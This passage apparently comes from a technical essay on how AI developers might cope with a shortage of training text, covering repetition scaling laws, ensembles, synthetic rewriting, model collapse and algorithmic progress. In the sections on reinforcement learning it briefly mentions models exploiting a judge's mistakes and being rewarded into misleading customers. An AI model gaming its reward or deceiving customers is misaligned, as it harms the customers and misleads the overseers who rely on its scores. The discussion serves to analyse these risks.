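The measurements for a few passes over the same text are convincing. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to the training set could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks that involved only ordinary language.

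But the formula assumes that another pass never makes a model worse, which the team said is untrue. Some of their models got worse midway through training, including those trained on the text 44 times. They expected that better regularization (techniques that help keep a model from fitting its training text too closely) could prevent this.

### When repetition does harm

A model trained on the same sentences enough times starts to memorise them. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on new text rises. This is called overfitting, and it happens sooner when the model is large and the text is scarce.

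In 2026 Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a correction. They count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so it punishes a large model on a small text most. (They also fitted two versions with more constants. In the one with the most, each further pass does more damage than the last.)

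Lovelace and colleagues therefore recommend larger models and fewer passes once compute is plentiful, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the size of the model. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The older recommendation, 950 million parameters and seven passes, gave a loss of 2.96, while the newer one, 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, lowered it to 2.88.

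*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the harm from repetition directly by comparing every repeated run with runs on fresh text. The extra loss depended on the same combination, R × N/U. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but by four or five passes repeated tokens were worth on average only half as much, at least for models trained near the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten passes.

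Their results also clear up a disagreement about whether repetition hurts large models more than small ones. On a fixed billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes and one with 2 billion after about four. When the researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes stayed near four. Training on each portion several times in a row was far worse than spreading the passes out, and the benefit of repetition faded faster for computer code than for books.

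Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the older idea of effective data but let the ceiling R\* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text. They divide training into three regimes. A run is compute-bound while further passes over the same text still lower the loss, data-bound when only new text would lower it, and model-bound when only more parameters would. In their fits, the compute-bound regime narrows as models grow, so large models gain less from repeated text. Extrapolating, they recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the compute-optimal ratio, and fewer for anything larger.

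Chai and Xiong found that repeats gain value when a model has more text per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found that they lose value. Chai and Xiong blame the method of working backwards from a fitted curve, because where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated amount of data. When they tried this method on their own runs, the trend disappeared.

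### Spending computation to save text

If text is scarce and computing power isn't, a developer can use computation very inefficiently in order to learn more from each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) took 200 million tokens of web text, set no limit on computation, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach on text the model hadn't seen.

Under the usual method, the models soon overfitted with more passes or more parameters, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss this method reached was 3.75. The most helpful change was to weight decay, a standard form of regularization that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that the model keeps only patterns the text repeatedly reinforces. Developers typically set it to 0.1, but the best value found for the larger models was about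 30 times higher. With that setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The fitted curve levels off at 3.43, the predicted loss for an infinitely large model.

They then trained an ensemble of models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model started from different random parameters and read the text in a different order. The models make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. The extrapolated loss for infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

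So the headline figure describes a training run that nobody can carry out. The measured gains are smaller but still large. One well-regularized model with 1.4 billion parameters was worth 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. To reduce this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single student of the same size as each member on the mixture. The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36. The student was an eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83% of its reduction in loss.

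The improvement carried over to three simple benchmarks, on which the best ensemble scored 9% better on average than the best model without strong regularization. The team also gave an existing model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% on average, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens available. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the researchers tuned its training settings but took those of the 73-billion-token model from earlier work.

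Later studies have added to these gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in the input and had the model predict the next token from what was left, alongside its normal training. With strong weight decay already in place, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The method requires running every batch through the model twice.

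Stronger regularization is hard to tune because the best setting depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of passes, and a frontier run is too expensive to repeat for trial and error. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of these three quantities and fitted formulas to the results. The ideal weight decay rises with model size and the number of passes, and falls as the amount of text grows. They also showed that with the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues, which keeps weight decay fixed, the predicted loss gets worse as compute increases beyond a modest budget. On 100 million tokens, that recipe did no better than a loss of 3.35. Baron and colleagues got below 3.20 with adjusted settings and ensembles, using formulas fitted to runs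 with at most a twelfth of the compute.

All of this uses a great deal of computation. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training a single 1.4-billion-parameter model doubled the value of 200 million tokens of text, but took about 1,100 times the compute of an ordinary compute-optimal run on them. At that ratio, doubling the value of 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 16 times what electricity was expected to allow by 2030. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training two models on 100 trillion tokens becomes better than training one at about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These are very long extrapolations, but both suggest that developers won't have enough spare computation this decade to use ensembles on the whole web.

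Developers have plenty of compute to reach the threshold for smaller bodies of text. With 10 billion tokens, the same rule puts it at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier run. A specialised branch of mathematics or a language with few speakers could have about that much text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens for Basque or Slovenian. These methods will probably be used first in areas like these, where text is already scarce.

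### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

A diffusion language model learns by predicting hidden tokens from the visible ones, rather than by predicting the next token. The training program hides a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the same sentence becomes a new exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that this lets diffusion models get more out of repeated text, and compares them with next-token models using the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues.

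Xu and colleagues reproduced the diffusion models' advantage, then mostly removed it by strengthening weight decay. On 100 million tokens, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48, but the ordinary one improved more, to 3.42. They found similar results at two other sizes and concluded that the ordinary models in earlier comparisons had been under-regularized.

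The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound and its true loss may be lower. Xu and colleagues also tuned the other settings only for the ordinary model, so a carefully tuned diffusion model might outperform it again. On present evidence, though, the benefit of diffusion seems to come from randomly hiding words, which can also be used to train an ordinary model.

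### From 100 million tokens to 100 trillion

Most of these experiments used models with well under 2 billion parameters and at most a few billion unique tokens. The formulas fitted to them disagree badly about anything much larger. Consider again the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with 41 trillion parameters and about eight passes over 100 trillion tokens:

- By the 2023 formula, those passes are worth about 670 trillion fresh tokens, so the shortage of text costs almost nothing.
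- With the central values fitted by Qin and colleagues, they are worth about 110 trillion, and nearly everything after the first pass is wasted.
- By the formula from Chai and Xiong, repetition adds about 0.18 to the loss, and the developer would have done better to stop after one pass.

An extra 0.18 of loss would make the larger run worse than GPT-4, because the re-fitted scaling law puts a run the size of GPT-4 only 0.08 above the lowest possible loss. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, however, and strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70% in experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. The same cut here would leave a penalty of about 0.05, which would still cancel most of the gain from scaling.

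It's unlikely to be that bad. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that read its text four times, the formula from Chai and Xiong predicts an extra loss of about 0.03. Muennighoff and colleagues measured an increase of half a per cent in the total loss, which is probably nearer 0.01. This hints that repetition does less harm in larger models or with better training, though it is one comparison between two different set-ups. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, kept improving through more than four passes, but nobody trained a version on fresh text to compare it with.

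Extrapolating the benefits of regularization and ensembles is just as uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found a roughly fivefold saving each time. They suggest that the saving may persist at any scale, because the loss curves for all their methods fall at almost the same rate towards almost the same floor. However, the fitted floors range from 1.89 to 1.96. That difference of 0.07 matters little at 200 million tokens, but at 300 trillion it would determine whether the saving persists, because the re-fitted scaling law leaves only about 0.02 of loss for any method to remove.

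Better evidence would take a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues used 250,000 hours of H100 time to study models of up to 600 million parameters. When they fitted their formula to only the two smallest models, its predictions for the rest were typically off by about 8% of the loss over a twentyfold range of sizes. The experiments also used dense models. It isn't clear whether overfitting in a sparse model depends on all the parameters or only the active ones, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the two counts differ by a factor of more than 30.

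We can therefore safely assume that models can usefully train on good text a few times at any scale likely this decade, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this repetition. The evidence that the text needed could be cut by a further factor of two to five is good for small collections of text but weak for the web as a whole.

### The comparison with a child

People learn language from far fewer words than large AI models do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by the age of 18, or roughly 160 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 200,000 times as many. One argument is that, since people can become fluent on so little language, current training must be wasting most of the information in its text, and a better method could make the shortage irrelevant.

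Children don't learn from words alone. They also see, touch, ask questions and get corrected. At the 30 tokens a second that Villalobos and colleagues used for video, sight adds about 8.5 billion tokens over 18 years of twelve waking hours a day. That is 50 times as much as the words but still several thousand times less than DeepSeek's training set. A higher conversion rate would narrow the gap further, but children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

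Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model starts with random numbers. Evolution is in a sense their pretraining, but its results had to fit into a genome of less than a gigabyte, far smaller than the parameters of a large model. This suggests that children inherit a good way of learning and some instincts, rather than a store of knowledge. Researchers could in principle find a similar way of learning for models.

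The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be about what each of them is supposed to know.

Unlike an 18-year-old, a model has to answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages. No learning method can extract the facts this requires from text that doesn't contain them. A more efficient learner might need to see a fact only once or twice instead of hundreds of times, but it would still need to read broadly.

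The comparison is good evidence that large savings in data are possible, at least for fluency and general reasoning, but it shows little about how to achieve them. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, close to what a person hears while growing up. With that much text, their five-model ensemble had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much data, while the gap to be closed is a factor of about 200,000.

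## Can AI systems generate the training data they need?

When human-written text runs short, a developer can have a model generate training data. The model can rewrite existing documents, write new ones from a prompt, or practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Rewriting works well in experiments, but mostly by getting more out of text that already exists. Practice on checkable problems can teach a model things that nobody has written down, but it needs a steady supply of problems and reliable checkers.

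### Rewriting existing text

The developer gives a document to a generator, often a fairly small model, with an instruction such as "turn this into questions and answers", then adds the new version to the training set alongside the original. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about California generating 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rewritten sentence contains the same facts, but the model being trained has to predict them in different words.

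In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When a third of the training text was rewritten web pages, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary web pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary pages, and the best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. Some of the speedup probably came from the rewriting cleaning up the text, because the ordinary pages were unfiltered.

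DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a similar gain in *BeyondWeb* (2025). A model with 8 billion parameters trained on its synthetic data needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text. That is a 7.7-fold speed-up, but the speed-up over the best public synthetic dataset was only 2.7-fold.

These experiments measured how much computation rewriting saves when natural text is plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, instead measured how much generated text helps when the amount of natural text is fixed. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, along with 32 rewrites of every document by an 8-billion-parameter generator. The rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much natural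 text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. The most effective method, which raised it to 1.80, kept the original document whole and inserted generated explanations of how each part followed from what came before.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a text generator alongside the model that learned from its output. They rewarded the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text the model had not yet absorbed, and they updated it whenever the model stopped improving. With a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters performed as if they had 3.4 to 5.2 times the effective data that plain repetition gave them. However, this figure comes from benchmark scores, and Yu and Xiong used a collection of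 instruction tasks to decide which text was useful, so the generator may have partly learned to write text that resembles test questions.

Generating the text is cheap. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens on H100 chips. At that rate, rewriting 100 trillion tokens once would cost $1.4 million to $3.5 million, less than 1% of the roughly $500 million cost of a frontier training run.

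### Do rewrites still help large models?

Qin and colleagues also fitted their formula for repeated text to paraphrases, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The formula has a limit on how much paraphrases can add, however many are used. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants put this limit at 18 times the original text for a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. If the extrapolation to 7 billion holds, paraphrasing is nearly useless for large models.

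In October 2026 Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested a much larger model and found a clear benefit. Their scaling law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(S) + F(S, D, T)

S is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of natural text available. The lowest possible loss, E, now depends on S, and F is a penalty for repeating natural text. They also count the cost of generation:

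C = 6ND + 4GSD

G is the number of parameters in the generator, which uses the usual 2G operations for each token it reads or writes.

They fitted this law to small runs with plentiful natural text. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOP. To test the prediction, they trained models with 22 billion parameters at four shares of rewrites. The model with 32% rewrites did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. Over 16 sources of text, its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte (a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens), against 1.061 without rewrites.

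The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Qin and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text the models had trained on, while Roberts and colleagues trained theirs on educational web pages and tested them on a mixture that included social media and program code. A third of the average improvement in the second study came from one source in that mixture, a collection of code, and there was no improvement on one standard sample of web pages. The generator had already trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of code, so its rewrites could supply some of what the educational pages lacked.

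A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues more closely resembles a real data shortage. They limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriter on it, and then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites. The only outside help the rewriter received was 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% to 71% as the compute budget increased.

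The gain was smaller with another collection of text, and the budget did not include training the rewriter. Still, this is good evidence that a model can benefit from text produced by a rewriter no larger than itself.

### Writing new text from prompts

A developer can also give the generator only a topic and ask for a textbook chapter, a story or a set of exercises. This doesn't require a good source document, but any facts have to come from the generator's memory.

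Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web pages. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on a mixture with one-third textbooks became better than training on ordinary web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse. In small runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

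In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI compared text written from prompts with simple summaries of web pages. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Models trained on text from prompts scored 47.1% on average, compared with 46.7% for summaries and 45.5% for repeated original text. The textbook style may therefore help largely because it packs facts more densely, which summaries also do.

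Some developers have trained models on large amounts of generated text. Tramel reports that about 40% of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, or 400 billion tokens, was synthetic. He doubts that prompting models to write text can supply trillions of tokens, because someone would have to list everything a model should know.

Generating data from source documents avoids the need for such a list, but the benefits still level off. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) tested this approach in mathematics with a 123-billion-parameter generator and reported that the gains flattened out at about 300 billion tokens.

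### Where does the new information come from?

In the usual mathematical sense, a fixed procedure can't add information to its input. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them down adds no information, but it does help a student who can't work them out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information that counts what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. A generator can do some of the learner's work in advance, for example by spelling out a step that the original data skipped.

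Generators can also connect documents that a model would otherwise read separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found pairs of related documents in a training set and taught a model to write the second from the first. They then used it to produce 75 billion tokens from 10 billion real ones. The method used no outside model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of the real and synthetic text combined. Compared with repeating the real text 20 times, this gave 42% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given.

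Automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the generated documents, compared with 2% of the real ones. When Yang and colleagues started from 50 billion real tokens instead of 10 billion, the share of generated documents with errors fell to 9%.

In most of the other experiments, the generator had learned from text that the new model never saw:

| Experiment | Parameters in the trained model | Parameters in the generator | Had the generator learned from other text? |
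|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 300 million | 8 billion | yes |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | about 1 billion | yes |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | up to 22 billion | 1.7 billion | yes |
| Roberts and colleagues, limited text | 550 million to 3 billion | same as trained model | 1,000 example rewrites |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 3 billion | no |

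A stronger generator doesn't seem to be necessary. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. In *BeyondWeb*, the gains from larger generators were marginal beyond 3 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter model from Roberts and colleagues had a lower loss than its generator on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the generator's training compute.

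Rewriting text cannot reliably add a fact that is missing from both the source and the generator. The last two rows of the table are therefore the most relevant to a frontier developer whose generator was already trained on the whole web. Even if such a developer made its text five times as useful for training, the gain would support 25 times the compute, which is only two years of growth at the recent pace.

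### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each is trained on the previous one's output, which they called model collapse. Tramel writes that collapsing models lose rare material and produce increasingly similar outputs.

Random sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a generator has learned 100 different documents and writes 100 more, each a copy of one chosen at random. The next generator learns only from those copies, and the process repeats. The chance that the first generator never copies a particular document is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so about 63 of the originals survive the first round. About 47 survive two rounds, 27 survive five and 16 survive ten. The process doesn't favor any document, but one that has disappeared can't come back. Rare subjects are most at risk. A subject with two documents has a 13% chance of vanishing in the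 first round, while one with 20 is almost certain to survive it.

Adding synthetic data to the existing data, instead of replacing it, keeps the original documents in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that a model's error levels off when synthetic data is added this way.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose someone estimates an average from a set of real measurements, generates an equally large artificial set around that estimate, and estimates the average again. If each new set replaces the last, every round adds as much variance (average squared error) as the first estimate had, so the variance doubles after one round and is 11 times the original after ten. If all the sets are kept, the newest makes up half the data in the first round, a third in the second and so on, so it adds only 1/4, then 1/9, of the original variance. The total approaches 1 + 1/4 +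 1/9 + ... = π²/6, about 1.64 times the original. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies how widely this result holds.

Keeping the real data limits the damage here, but adding artificial data still makes the estimate worse. So keeping the real data can explain why models don't collapse, but not why rewriting improves them.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data isn't enough if the synthetic data is consistently wrong. For example, if a tenth of the data comes from a source whose average is too high by 1, the combined average stays too high by 0.1 however much data there is. The paper proves a similar result for a simplified model and concludes that the harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) considers a developer who collects new real data every round. Performance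 still declines once the amount of synthetic data passes a threshold, but giving the real data enough weight prevents collapse.

*Position* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to these different assumptions. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of ordinary pretraining and saw no deterioration from rewritten text, though generated textbooks did show some of the predicted patterns. The usual rewriting method avoids the most dangerous loop because every rewrite starts from a human document and the original stays in the training set. Human documents are harder to find as the web fills with model output, so Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

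### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and the new information comes from a checker, which might run code against tests or compare the result of a calculation with a known answer. The model can therefore learn a solution that isn't in any document.

But as the model improves, it also learns less from problems that have become easy. In a common version of the method, the training program compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 99% or 1% of the time, only 8% of groups do. An improving model therefore needs a continual supply of harder problems that it can still sometimes solve.

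Harder problems also need more accurate checkers. Suppose 1% of answers are right, and the checker accepts all of them but also 2% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the accepted answers are then wrong, and training on them reinforces the kinds of errors the checker misses.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the scarce resource is therefore not text but independent evidence of what is true. They are particularly concerned about long tasks in unreliable surroundings, such as a website that shows out-of-date stock. If each step has a 90% chance of working, a six-step task succeeds only 53% of the time. At 20 steps this falls to 12%, so a model that did everything right would usually be marked as having failed. (The calculation assumes independent steps and no second attempts.)

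### How far does more reinforcement learning help?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

P = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

P₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, reaches 40% when C = M, 56% with ten times that compute and 59.6% with a hundred times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless a better method or better problems raise the ceiling.

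The researchers tested the curve in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and predictions from the early part of the run closely matched the final result. They also found that some methods that look better in small runs are predicted to do worse in large ones. If each GPU ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the test would have used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-4's training compute, so applying the curve to the largest runs still means extrapolating far beyond the test.

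*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. It found a power law, and larger models learned more from the same compute. The power law doesn't necessarily contradict the S-shaped curve, because the two can look alike over a limited range.

### Does it help with work that a program can't check?

The 100,000-hour run tested models on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. A higher score on these doesn't show that a model has become better at giving legal advice or choosing a research question.

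Indirect evidence suggests that gains depend heavily on what a model has already learned. Tramel cites research in which reinforcement learning amplified patterns already present after pretraining. He also describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 32% on a programming test when a fifth of its pretraining data was reasoning examples, and 13% when none of it was. DeepSeek used separate specialist models in training V4, which also hints that practice in one field doesn't fully carry over to others.

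Broad gains are still possible, since habits such as checking one's work could help with almost any task. But in open-ended work, both training and measuring the gains are difficult because someone has to judge the results.

### What would relieve the shortage of problems and checkers?

Automatically generating reliable problems would be a useful advance. This already works for some programming tasks. For example, a model can translate a program from Python to C++, and a computer can run both versions to see whether they agree. Tramel describes how Nvidia generated 9 million science examples by having a model write questions inspired by real passages, then answer them without seeing the passages. Writing the questions is easy to automate, but the answers may be wrong, so outside code and mathematics this method still needs a good way to check them.

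For open-ended work, the checker could be another model. Yu and Xiong used a small model to judge whether rewritten text was faithful to its source, and it was right 95% of the time. But that question is fairly narrow, and the judge could compare the two texts. An essay or a business plan has no source text to check against, and a model trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers still need to discover how to build a judge that stays accurate while another model is training against it.

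After release, AI systems could also learn from the results of their work. Ding and Wang propose commercial platforms as a source of feedback, because a cleared payment or a delivered shipment can be confirmed without relying on the model's output. They work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though they propose experiments that could refute it.

Real-world results can also be misleading. A sale depends on the product as well as the sales message, and rewarding sales could teach a model to mislead customers. In many fields, results are also slow to arrive. A flaw in a contract may go unnoticed for years, and more computation would not make that feedback arrive sooner.

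## How much computation can better algorithms save?

If a new training method needs half the compute of the old one to produce an equally good model, the developer also needs about half the chip time and electricity. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so halving the compute needed offsets about five months of growth. The new method doesn't help with a shortage of text unless it also lets the model learn more from each token.

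One method is more algorithmically efficient than another if it needs less compute to reach the same performance. To compare two methods, researchers train models of several sizes with each, plot performance against training compute and fit a curve to each method's results. They then use the curves to find how much compute each method needs to reach a given level of performance. The ratio of the two amounts is the saving.

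In a hypothetical example, an old method reaches a loss of 2.6 with 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.4 with 10²¹ and 2.2 with 10²². A new method reaches 2.4 with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it cuts the computation needed by a factor of five. If it came out two years after the old one, efficiency grew by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, per year. If a developer then uses the new method to train a much larger model and gets a loss of 1.9, there is no old-method model that good to compare it with, so researchers have to estimate the saving by extrapolating the old method's curve. Much of the disagreement about rates of progress comes from such extrapolations.

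A method can also save one resource while using more of another. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design that uses 25% more compute per token. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to match the design's loss, but only 1.10 times as much compute (1.38 divided by 1.25).

### How fast is efficiency improving?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for a little more every year. They estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold improvement each year.

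Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Selection bias in observational estimates*, points out that if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimated rate comes out too low. The rate comes out too high if the best methods belong to developers with little compute. The error can be large in either direction.

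Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that would last longer than any single test, since models now master most tests within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by fitting

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit places all of them on one scale. The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

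capability = k × ln F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

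The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a 4-fold improvement a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a 20-fold improvement. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the post draws a line through the models that reached that score with record-low training compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold.

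Some of the lines are based on very few models. The improvement is 2.1-fold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold at the next score down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the improvement would be 240-million-fold.

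Still, catching up is probably much faster than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the usual count leaves out the large model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Later models may also score higher partly because they were trained on questions like those in the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. A critic in the comments on MIRI's full post raised several of these objections and called the method unreliable, but predicted that the compute needed for a particular benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

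The other estimates all rely on models that somebody else trained, but Patel and Han (2026) trained their own for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with every combination of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year.

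| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | frontier capability on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | catching up with an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |
| Patel and Han | small controlled training runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
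| Epoch AI | best guess for all training, including after pretraining | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Even estimates that agree may not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things. Estimates also depend on the choice of target. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI explains that a hard target makes new methods look better, because an old method may need enormous compute to reach it or may be unable to reach it at all.

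The computation needed to reach a given benchmark score probably falls several-fold a year, but this doesn't show that architectures improve that fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and Epoch AI notes that their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

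### Which changes made the difference?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one part at a time to see how much worse the model got. After each change, they retuned the step size and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

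| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| rescaling signals after each block of the model | rescaling them before each block | 1.87× |
| plain gradient descent | AdamW, which adapts the step for each parameter | 1.67× |
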